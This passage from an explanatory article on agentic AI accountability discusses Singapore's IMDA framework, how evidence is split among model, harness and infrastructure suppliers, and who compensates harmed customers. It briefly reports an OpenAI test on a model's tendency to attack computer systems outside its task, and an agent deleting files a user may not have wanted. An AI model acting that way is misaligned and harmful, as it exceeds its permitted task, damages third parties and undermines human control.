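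The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents they get from another company. An organisation that ignores IMDA's advice on logs may therefore have to answer for an action it cannot explain.

### Who answers when several companies are involved

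The parts of one system often come from different companies. Early versions of Manus, for example, combined its developer's harness with Anthropic's Claude model and sandbox technology from E2B. If such a system makes a serious mistake, each company may hold a different part of the evidence.

| Company | What its records may show | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The text that the model received and wrote | What the tools then did |
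| Harness developer | The request, the briefs, the permissions and the tool calls | How training shaped the model's choice |
| Supplier of the machine | Commands, file changes and network connections | What the user asked for |
| Supplier of an outside subagent | That subagent's own steps | How the orchestrator used the result |

Cloudflare, which supplies both a place to run code and the software that manages it, advertises that all operations are "gated, audited, and observed". Such a record can show that an agent deleted a file, but not whether the user wanted that. To connect their records, the companies involved need a shared identifier for each run and contracts that let them exchange those records after a failure.

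IMDA holds the deployer, the organisation that uses the agents, mainly responsible. The deployer decides what to use them for and how much access to give them, and a harmed customer has one organisation to turn to. IMDA expects deployers to cover security, performance and data protection in their contracts with suppliers.

A deployer may be unable to inspect or correct what it has bought. IMDA acknowledges this and advises deployers to ask for a separate identity for each agent and logs of tool calls. If a supplier offers neither, the deployer should look for another product or keep sensitive data out of the system. A large bank may be able to insist on these terms, but a small shop probably has to accept the supplier's standard contract.

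The opposing view is that suppliers should answer for the parts they control, since only they can fix them. OpenAI accepts a version of this view for safety, writing that companies that build AI systems will need to keep them under meaningful human control. But OpenAI was writing about preventing harm, not offering to compensate a deployer's customers.

Dividing responsibility by component is also hard in practice, because a fault can come from the way components are combined. In a test OpenAI developed after the July incident, a model's tendency to attack computer systems outside its task fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the harness and system prompt of the public ChatGPT product. Gertler and colleagues caution that this figure applies only to that test. They also cite a programming benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of 50 tasks with one harness and 12% with another.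 When results depend this much on the pairing of model and harness, each developer can blame the other's component.

In IMDA's view, users also bear some responsibility, provided the organisation has told them what the agents can do, which data the agents can reach and what users are expected to check. People often approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, so a duty to check should not make users responsible for every mistake.

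A workable compromise is for the deployer to compensate the injured person first and then recover the money from whichever supplier was at fault. This spares a customer from investigating four companies, but the deployer still has to prove where the fault lay. In the ticket example, the log would show that the orchestrator left out the date, but not whether the model developer should have trained a more careful orchestrator or the harness developer should have copied the user's request into every brief.
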